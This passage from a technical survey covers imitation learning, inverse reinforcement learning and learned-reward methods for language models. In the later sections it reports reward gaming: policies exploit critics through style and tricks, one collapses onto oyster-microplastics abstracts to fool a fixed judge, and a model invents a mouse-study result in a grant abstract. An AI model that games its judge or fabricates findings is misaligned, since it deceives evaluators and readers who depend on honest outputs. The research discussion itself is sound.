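A learner can sometimes work out the missing information during an episode. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study a task with five levers, one of which is correct throughout the episode. The expert knows which one, while the learner sees only unreliable feedback after each pull. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90 per cent of the time and the feedback is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the learner pulls a wrong lever and gets negative feedback, it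 should multiply the odds that this lever is correct, relative to any one other lever, by 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. A cloned policy also treats its own pull as though the expert had made it, which multiplies the odds by a further 0.9/0.025 = 36. The combined factor is about 15, so the policy becomes more confident in the wrong lever and pulls it again.

In one of the paper's simulations, the offline learner still succeeded only one time in five after 2,000 pulls. Methods that practised with their own actions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The theory behind this result requires that early mistakes be recoverable and that the learner use its history. *BPP* (2026) reports that using history often makes robot imitation worse in practice, because policies learn irrelevant patterns in past observations. History helps mainly with facts that influenced the expert. *Learning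 Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes these from hidden variables that the expert could not see either, which act as noise and create false correlations in the recordings.

Another approach is to change the expert. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) train a software teacher on a representation that contains only the information shared by the teacher's and student's observations. In one task, an ordinary teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, so it never needs to turn, while the student sees only three cells ahead and has to look around. A teacher restricted to shared information has a reason to demonstrate looking around. A human operator could do something similar by steering the robot from its camera feed alone.

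The reward function can lack information too. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues left the food's position out of the reward model's inputs. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the reward model's inputs included the food's position. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without having the food's position as an input.

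### Options the expert did not have

A choice is evidence about a person's preferences only relative to the alternatives they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet. If a robot assumes the shopper considered both packets, it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

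Suppose the robot's expert chose C over A and B before the cycle path, which scores (0.9, 0.9), opened. If an algorithm assumes the only alternative was the cycle path, the expert seems to have rejected a route better on both features. Among weights of length at most 1, (−0.71, −0.71) fit this choice best, and both weights have the wrong sign. If the algorithm instead assumes all four routes were available, the soft-optimal fit at β = 0.1 is about (0.09, 0.09). These weights are small because C now looks like a mediocre choice, but they have the right signs, and a robot that optimises them takes the cycle path.

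Freedman and colleagues found the same difference in simulations on four small grids. They measured how much return the robot lost by inferring the reward from the wrong set of options instead of the correct one. When the robot's assumed set contained all the demonstrator's options and also a better one, the average loss was 0.23. When the assumed set also left out some of the demonstrator's real options, the average was 2.06 and the largest loss was 24.7. The median was zero in both cases, so the danger was not visible in most runs. The worst results came when the demonstration was the worst option in the assumed set, because the algorithm then learned the opposite of the true preferences.

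They recommend, when in doubt, assuming a larger set of options. This seems sensible, though they drew most of the sets at random, and the peanut example shows that too large a set can also mislead. In a separate test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot wrongly assumed the person had also considered a path that stayed away from the goal and avoided the lava, and it lost 0.67.

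The performance-gap procedure compares the expert with whatever the learner can do in the simulator, so it assumes the expert had those options. This is why the new cycle path misled the algorithm that searched the Euclidean ball.

The learner may also have fewer options than the expert. In a grid example from *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), stars are worth 1 and plus signs 0.9, and the teacher collects stars. The learner must avoid certain cells near the objects. If it matches the teacher's feature expectations as closely as it can, it earns less than it would by collecting plus signs. A teacher who knows about the restriction can demonstrate the best behaviour the learner can copy.

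### Several groups of demonstrators

Suppose half the operators care only about speed and take A, while half care only about distance and take B. The pooled feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5). A robot that chooses between A and B by coin toss has a gap of zero under every weighting, but each group gets the wrong route half the time and loses an average of 0.5 per trip. If the designer averages the groups' weights instead, the robot takes C. This beats the pooled demonstrations by 0.2 under every weighting on the simplex, but each group gets 0.7, compared with 1 from its own demonstrations.

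Group membership is also hidden information here, so the averaging result of Weihs and colleagues applies to cloned policies. If the robot can identify which group it is serving, the designer can learn a separate reward for each group. If one policy has to serve everyone, C may be a reasonable compromise, but the demonstrations do not determine how much each group should count. Pooling them gives more influence to whichever group recorded more trips. If the recordings include group labels, calculating each group's gap under rewards that fit that group would expose the conflict.

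Large robot datasets have a related problem, although their groups differ more in tasks and cameras than in goals. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes from many separate datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of those datasets, all three policies consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another.

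### Choosing which situations to demonstrate

The most direct remedy is to decide in advance which situations and combinations of conditions the demonstrations must cover. For the robot, this means recording both quiet days and market days, and ensuring that the type of day is not correlated with irrelevant conditions such as the weather.

More variety is not enough by itself. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations fell to zero. They measure the connection between a relevant factor and an irrelevant one by their normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no values in common, it equals

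4 / (4 + C)

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of both factors within both datasets. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common viewpoints per dataset, C is 4 and the measure falls to 0.5. But the viewpoint still reveals exactly which dataset, and so which task, an episode belongs to. Removing the shortcut completely requires overlap, such as the third object recorded from both viewpoints.

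When new demonstrations are too expensive to record, designers can sometimes rebalance the existing ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulls books from a shelf using one of two strategies. In the demonstrations, each strategy was more common with a particular background colour. A method called Cupid identified the demonstrations that caused failures, and rebalancing the data raised success to 84 per cent, though rebalancing cannot add a combination of strategy and colour that no demonstration contains.

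Designers can also vary the starting conditions. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use such changes to find observations that do not affect the expert's actions and hide them from the learner. Under their assumptions, the method never hides an observation that affects those actions. They tested it on only two simple control tasks.

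### Asking the expert about the learner's states

DAgger, the best-known method that queries the expert during training, has the expert label the states the learner reaches with the correct actions, then adds these labels to the training data. This corrects mistakes that take the learner into states missing from the recorded demonstrations.

de Haan and colleagues choose their questions more selectively. They train a single network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contains a different policy for each subset. The expert then answers questions about the states where these policies disagree most, and the algorithm keeps the subset that best predicts the answers. On two control tasks this outperformed DAgger with far fewer questions. To reach similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of questions on one task and tens of thousands on the other. Expert questions did not help on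 the Atari games, where running the policies and observing their total scores worked better. That alternative requires someone to score complete episodes.

Viano and colleagues prove that some offline methods that learn value functions can fail to match the expert even with unlimited demonstrations, because they can match the expert's return without visiting the same states. Their interactive method avoids this by training the policy one time step at a time and querying the expert at states that the already-trained steps reach. The number of queries in their guarantee grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the tolerated loss, so halving ε multiplies the number by 16.

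Asking the expert questions helps only in the situations where the learner practises. If the robot practises only on quiet days, the expert will keep telling it to take A. The robot may also receive different answers in states that look identical to it if the expert's answers depend on a calendar the robot can't see.

### Held-out environments and cautious choices

To detect a coverage failure, the designer has to hold out whole kinds of situation, for example by training the robot without market days and then testing it on them. Villin and colleagues tested on 1,000 unseen environments. The largest shortfall was 0.03 after cycling through ten evenly varied training environments, and 0.18 after training in only one. But a held-out test can cover only situations that someone has thought to include.

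If the robot is still uncertain, it can keep every reward that fits the demonstrations and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. After seeing only quiet days, it has to keep every weighting on the simplex. On a market day, A or B could be worse than the best route by as much as 1, while C can be worse by at most 0.3. The robot therefore takes C, although the demonstrations contain no evidence for it. It should compare losses relative to the best route, not raw returns, because demonstrations often leave a constant in each reward unknown.

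The robot can also request a demonstration when the candidate rewards disagree, as they do on the first market day but not on quiet days.

If the operator really cares only about speed, the cautious choice, C, loses 0.3 on every market day until someone corrects the robot. With neural-network rewards, finding every candidate that fits the demonstrations is also hard, and a few trained networks may all share the same mistake. The set must also contain the true reward. If no candidate accounts for noise, the same loud route may score highest under all of them, and the robot will take it without asking.

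## Applying the method to language models

The delivery robot's training loop also works for a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the model, which assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The demonstrations are reference answers written by people or by a stronger model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process in which only the reward is missing. Behaviour cloning for language models is called supervised fine-tuning, and it raises the probability of each token in the reference answers.

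Some tasks have a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Reinforcement learning with verifiers has greatly improved models' reasoning, but no program can reliably check a poem or a grant proposal. There are many good examples of both, so researchers have tried to learn a reward from them.

### Why reward learning can reduce to fine-tuning

Adding a given token to a text always gives the same new text, so only the model's own choices are random after the prompt. The luck term that separates the min-max loss from maximum likelihood in random environments is therefore zero, provided the model and the expert answer the same prompts. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) starts from maximum likelihood and arrives at the same kind of reward update as in the robot's loop, one that widens the performance gap between expert and model.

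If the reward class is rich enough to encode every policy the model can represent, the best reward encodes the policy that fine-tuning would find anyway. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a similar equivalence for training on human preferences. They also point out that passing data through a reward model can lose information, and that neither this step nor sampling the model's own answers can create any.

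Restricting the reward class changes the result. Suppose a language model has to name the robot's route. It starts with equal probabilities for A, B and C, and every reference answer is C. Fine-tuning pushes the probability of C towards 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the policy gets an entropy bonus with β = 0.5, the trained model answers C with probability e²/(e² + 2), or 79 per cent. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, use a similar example to argue that learning a reward preserves more of what the model already knew. That is useful if the other answers are also good, but here it makes the robot take a worse route on 21 per cent of trips.

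Li and colleagues' paper was an early attempt to learn rewards from fine-tuning data. One of its two methods trains a separate reward model, and the other raises the log-probability of reference answers relative to answers the model wrote itself. In its exact form, the second method is the same as fine-tuning, because a model's probabilities sum to 1 and so the term for its own answers averages to zero. Swamy and colleagues prove this for a closely related method, self-play fine-tuning. The practical version of Li and colleagues' method differs from fine-tuning because it passes the comparison through a logistic function and reuses answers from earlier versions of the model. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03, about the same as the 61.02 that self-play fine-tuning reached.

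### What a learned reward can add

The strongest reason to learn a reward is probably that modern models reason in text before they answer, while most reference answers don't include reasoning. Fine-tuning such a model on answers alone would require summing the probability of each answer over every possible line of reasoning, which is impractical. Reinforcement learning only has to sample some reasoning and score the resulting answer.

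Training on the model's own text may also help. The usual argument for such practice is that it teaches the learner to recover from mistakes, but Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to a model that can't take back what it has written. But a reasoning model can at least reject an earlier attempt. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the model has to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6, and finds the solution on its twentieth try. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accounts for the sequence more directly, by adding a term to the fine-tuning loss that links the values of successive tokens.

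A third possible benefit arises when the reward is simpler than the policy. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model may need less data to learn a good checker than to learn to produce solutions. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well under a simple checker. In experiments on summarisation, Swamy and colleagues found less evidence against this explanation than against the alternatives they tested.

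Finally, a reward can rank answers after training. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that even ordinary fine-tuning is equivalent to a simplified form of IQ-Learn, and uses the resulting token rewards for a further round of reinforcement learning.

### Three ways to set up the critic

Three recent methods train a critic to provide the reward. They differ mainly in what the critic receives.

| Method | Demonstrations needed | What the critic receives | Reward for the model |
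|---|---|---|---|
| RARO | Answers | The question, an expert answer and a model answer | Whether the critic mistakes the model's answer for the expert's |
| R-AIRL | Answers with the expert's reasoning | The question and the reasoning up to each token | The critic's logit at one or more tokens |
| Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL) | Answers | The question and one answer | The probability that the answer is a reference |

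All three improve the policy with group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

In Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, a single language model plays both policy and critic. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy reasons about a batch of questions and answers them.
2. The critic compares each answer with the expert's, reasons in text, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.
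3. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and, on the mathematical tasks, 0.55 for a tie. One update then trains the model in both roles.

With these rewards, the critic gets a higher expected reward by declaring a tie whenever its confidence is below 55 per cent. Presenting answers in pairs gives the critic something to compare each one with, which matters most when the policy is nearly as good as the expert.

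R-AIRL, from *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, scores the reasoning itself. Its critic is a classifier that can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. After 250 warm-up steps for the critic, training alternates between three critic updates and one policy update.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) presents RAL. RAL's critic, called the judge, is a separate model that can be much larger than the policy. The judge never receives the policy's reasoning, so the policy can reason in any way that leads to a convincing answer.

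### Keeping the critic from judging style

A critic can often distinguish the expert's reasoning by its length or formatting, and a policy trained on that critic would learn only the style. R-AIRL addresses this by labelling the policy's reasoning as positive if it reaches the expert's final answer and as negative otherwise. It also labels corrupted copies of the expert's reasoning, such as those with altered numbers or operators, as negative. Both the expert's style and the policy's style therefore appear under both labels.

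On grade-school arithmetic with a 3-billion-parameter model, checking for the same answer raised accuracy from 31 to 56 per cent. Adding corruptions had little effect on accuracy but made the reward better at ranking answers. With both safeguards, the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54. However, R-AIRL's tests use arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, where comparing final answers is almost the same as running a verifier. The results therefore provide little evidence that R-AIRL would work on tasks with no single correct answer.

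RARO draws half of the critic's examples from earlier rounds. Without these, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 35.4 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 41.3 for the full method and 35.7 for fine-tuning. When the critic did not write out its reasoning, it declared a tie every time and the model scored 35.9.

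RAL limits the discriminator instability described earlier by skipping most judge updates while the judge's accuracy is above a threshold. Bou and colleagues argue that once the policy has copied the superficial features of the references, the judge has to detect deeper ones. Larger judges did this better. On an arithmetic puzzle, a policy with 1.7 billion parameters scored 72 per cent when trained with a judge of the same size, and 88 per cent with a judge of 32 billion parameters.

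Another experiment used a judge that never updates. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to tell generated abstracts from real biomedical ones, and the policy was rewarded for fooling it. The reward kept rising, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, which is not a biomedical topic. With a judge that kept learning, the abstracts stayed varied and nearly all were biomedical.

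### Comparison with a verifier

The table compares each method with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning from a verifier. The R-AIRL results are for rewards given only at the last token.

| Method and task | Fine-tuning | Learned reward | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARO, arithmetic puzzle (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| RARO, mathematics (7 billion) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
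| R-AIRL, grade-school arithmetic (Qwen2.5, 7 billion) | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| R-AIRL, science and other subjects (Llama 3.1, 8 billion) | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| RAL, four-digit multiplication (0.6 billion) | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| RAL, arithmetic puzzle in code (1.7 billion) | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| RAL, chemical formulas (8 billion) | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

RARO clearly beats fine-tuning but does not match the verifier, and it needs more training steps. R-AIRL beats fine-tuning in seven of nine model-dataset combinations and trails the verifier by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points. Scoring every token was much less stable, and with Qwen2.5 it reduced accuracy on grade-school arithmetic to 38.4 per cent.

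RAL has the best results, but several things make them look better than they are. The fine-tuned models answered without reasoning, which probably explains much of why they scored only 0.5 per cent on multiplication. RAL also trained for longer than the verifier baselines, and its judges in these tests had four to nearly twenty times as many parameters as the policy. On multiplication and the puzzle, its lead over the verifier baselines is within the margin of error.

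The judge's lead over the verifier is larger on chemical formulas, although plain fine-tuning did best on this task. A verifier that only marks answers right or wrong gives no signal when every answer in a group is wrong, whereas the judge can still score the better attempts higher.

The judge also had information that was not in the demonstrations. It was a pretrained language model, so it may already have learned some arithmetic and chemistry, and its prompt for the code puzzle included the rules for a valid solution. The experiments therefore show that a capable judge can replace a verifier during training, but not that it learned the rules from demonstrations alone.

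All three papers also used task performance to choose which version of the trained model to report. Someone without a verifier would need another way to decide when to stop training, and the training curves may not help. In some R-AIRL runs, the learned reward rose and the critic's accuracy fell towards chance, as they would in successful training, but the answers did not improve.

The methods need thousands of demonstrations. RARO used about 130,000 puzzle solutions by GPT-5, 103,000 mathematics answers and 40,000 poems. RAL used 5,000 to 20,000 references per task, and R-AIRL's medical dataset had about 7,000 training questions with reasoning. R-AIRL's requirement is the hardest to meet, even though its dataset is smaller, because expert reasoning is usually harder to collect than answers.

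### Using the reward after training

R-AIRL provides the most evidence that a frozen reward remains useful. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers beat choosing one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the unstable policy that had scored 38.4 per cent. Rewards trained on other datasets or with other models also improved the ranking of a fine-tuned model's answers in all 18 combinations tested.

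The reward can also help locate errors. The researchers inserted a single mistake into correct arithmetic reasoning and looked for the largest drop in reward. With a score for every token, the largest drop was within one token of the mistake in 48 to 66 per cent of cases, 36 to 54 percentage points better than chance. But the mistakes were altered numbers and operators, the same kinds that the critic had learned to reject, so it may do worse on unfamiliar errors.

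RARO's critic can choose among answers in a knockout tournament. With 16 candidates per question, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent. Bou and colleagues discard RAL's judge after training.

None of the main experiments in the three papers included the harder test of training a new policy from scratch on the frozen reward. Such a policy could learn to produce answers that the reward scores too highly, as the policy trained on the fixed Haiku judge did.

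### Task performance and human intentions

These experiments mostly measure whether the model solves tasks or produces text that resembles the references, which is different from recovering what the references' writers wanted.

The biomedical abstracts are the best evidence that a judge can infer an unstated goal. Neither the policy's prompt nor the learning judge's prompt mentioned biomedicine, yet the policy learned to write about it. However, the topic is visible in every reference, which is not usually true of an author's reasons for writing.

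In Cai and colleagues' poetry experiment, GPT-5 preferred the trained model's poem to the human poet's 25 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent after fine-tuning. This suggests the poems improved by GPT-5's standards, but it doesn't show that the critic learned what the poets valued. Cai and colleagues say it is still hard to extract stable criteria from the critic, even though its judgements come with written explanations. The critic's preferences can also change greatly during training.

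RAL's largest experiment shows how good imitation can conflict with what people want. A model with 32 billion parameters learned to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles alone. Evaluators who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD saw a real and a generated abstract side by side, and mistook the generated one for the real one 55 per cent of the time. The rate was 44 per cent before training and 21 to 37 per cent for three leading commercial models. Five language models acting as evaluators made this mistake 35 per cent of the time on average.

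One of the generated abstracts claims that a new treatment for kidney injury outperformed the most advanced drug candidate in preliminary studies in mice. The model invented this result, since it had only the proposal's title. Real applicants often report preliminary findings, so inventing some makes an abstract more convincing. The judge receives only the title and abstract, so it cannot check whether the experiments took place.

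An applicant who cares about accuracy and one who only wants funding could write the same abstract, and the judge would learn the same reward from both. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real research results to both the policy and the judge. The judge could then learn to penalise claims that the results don't support.
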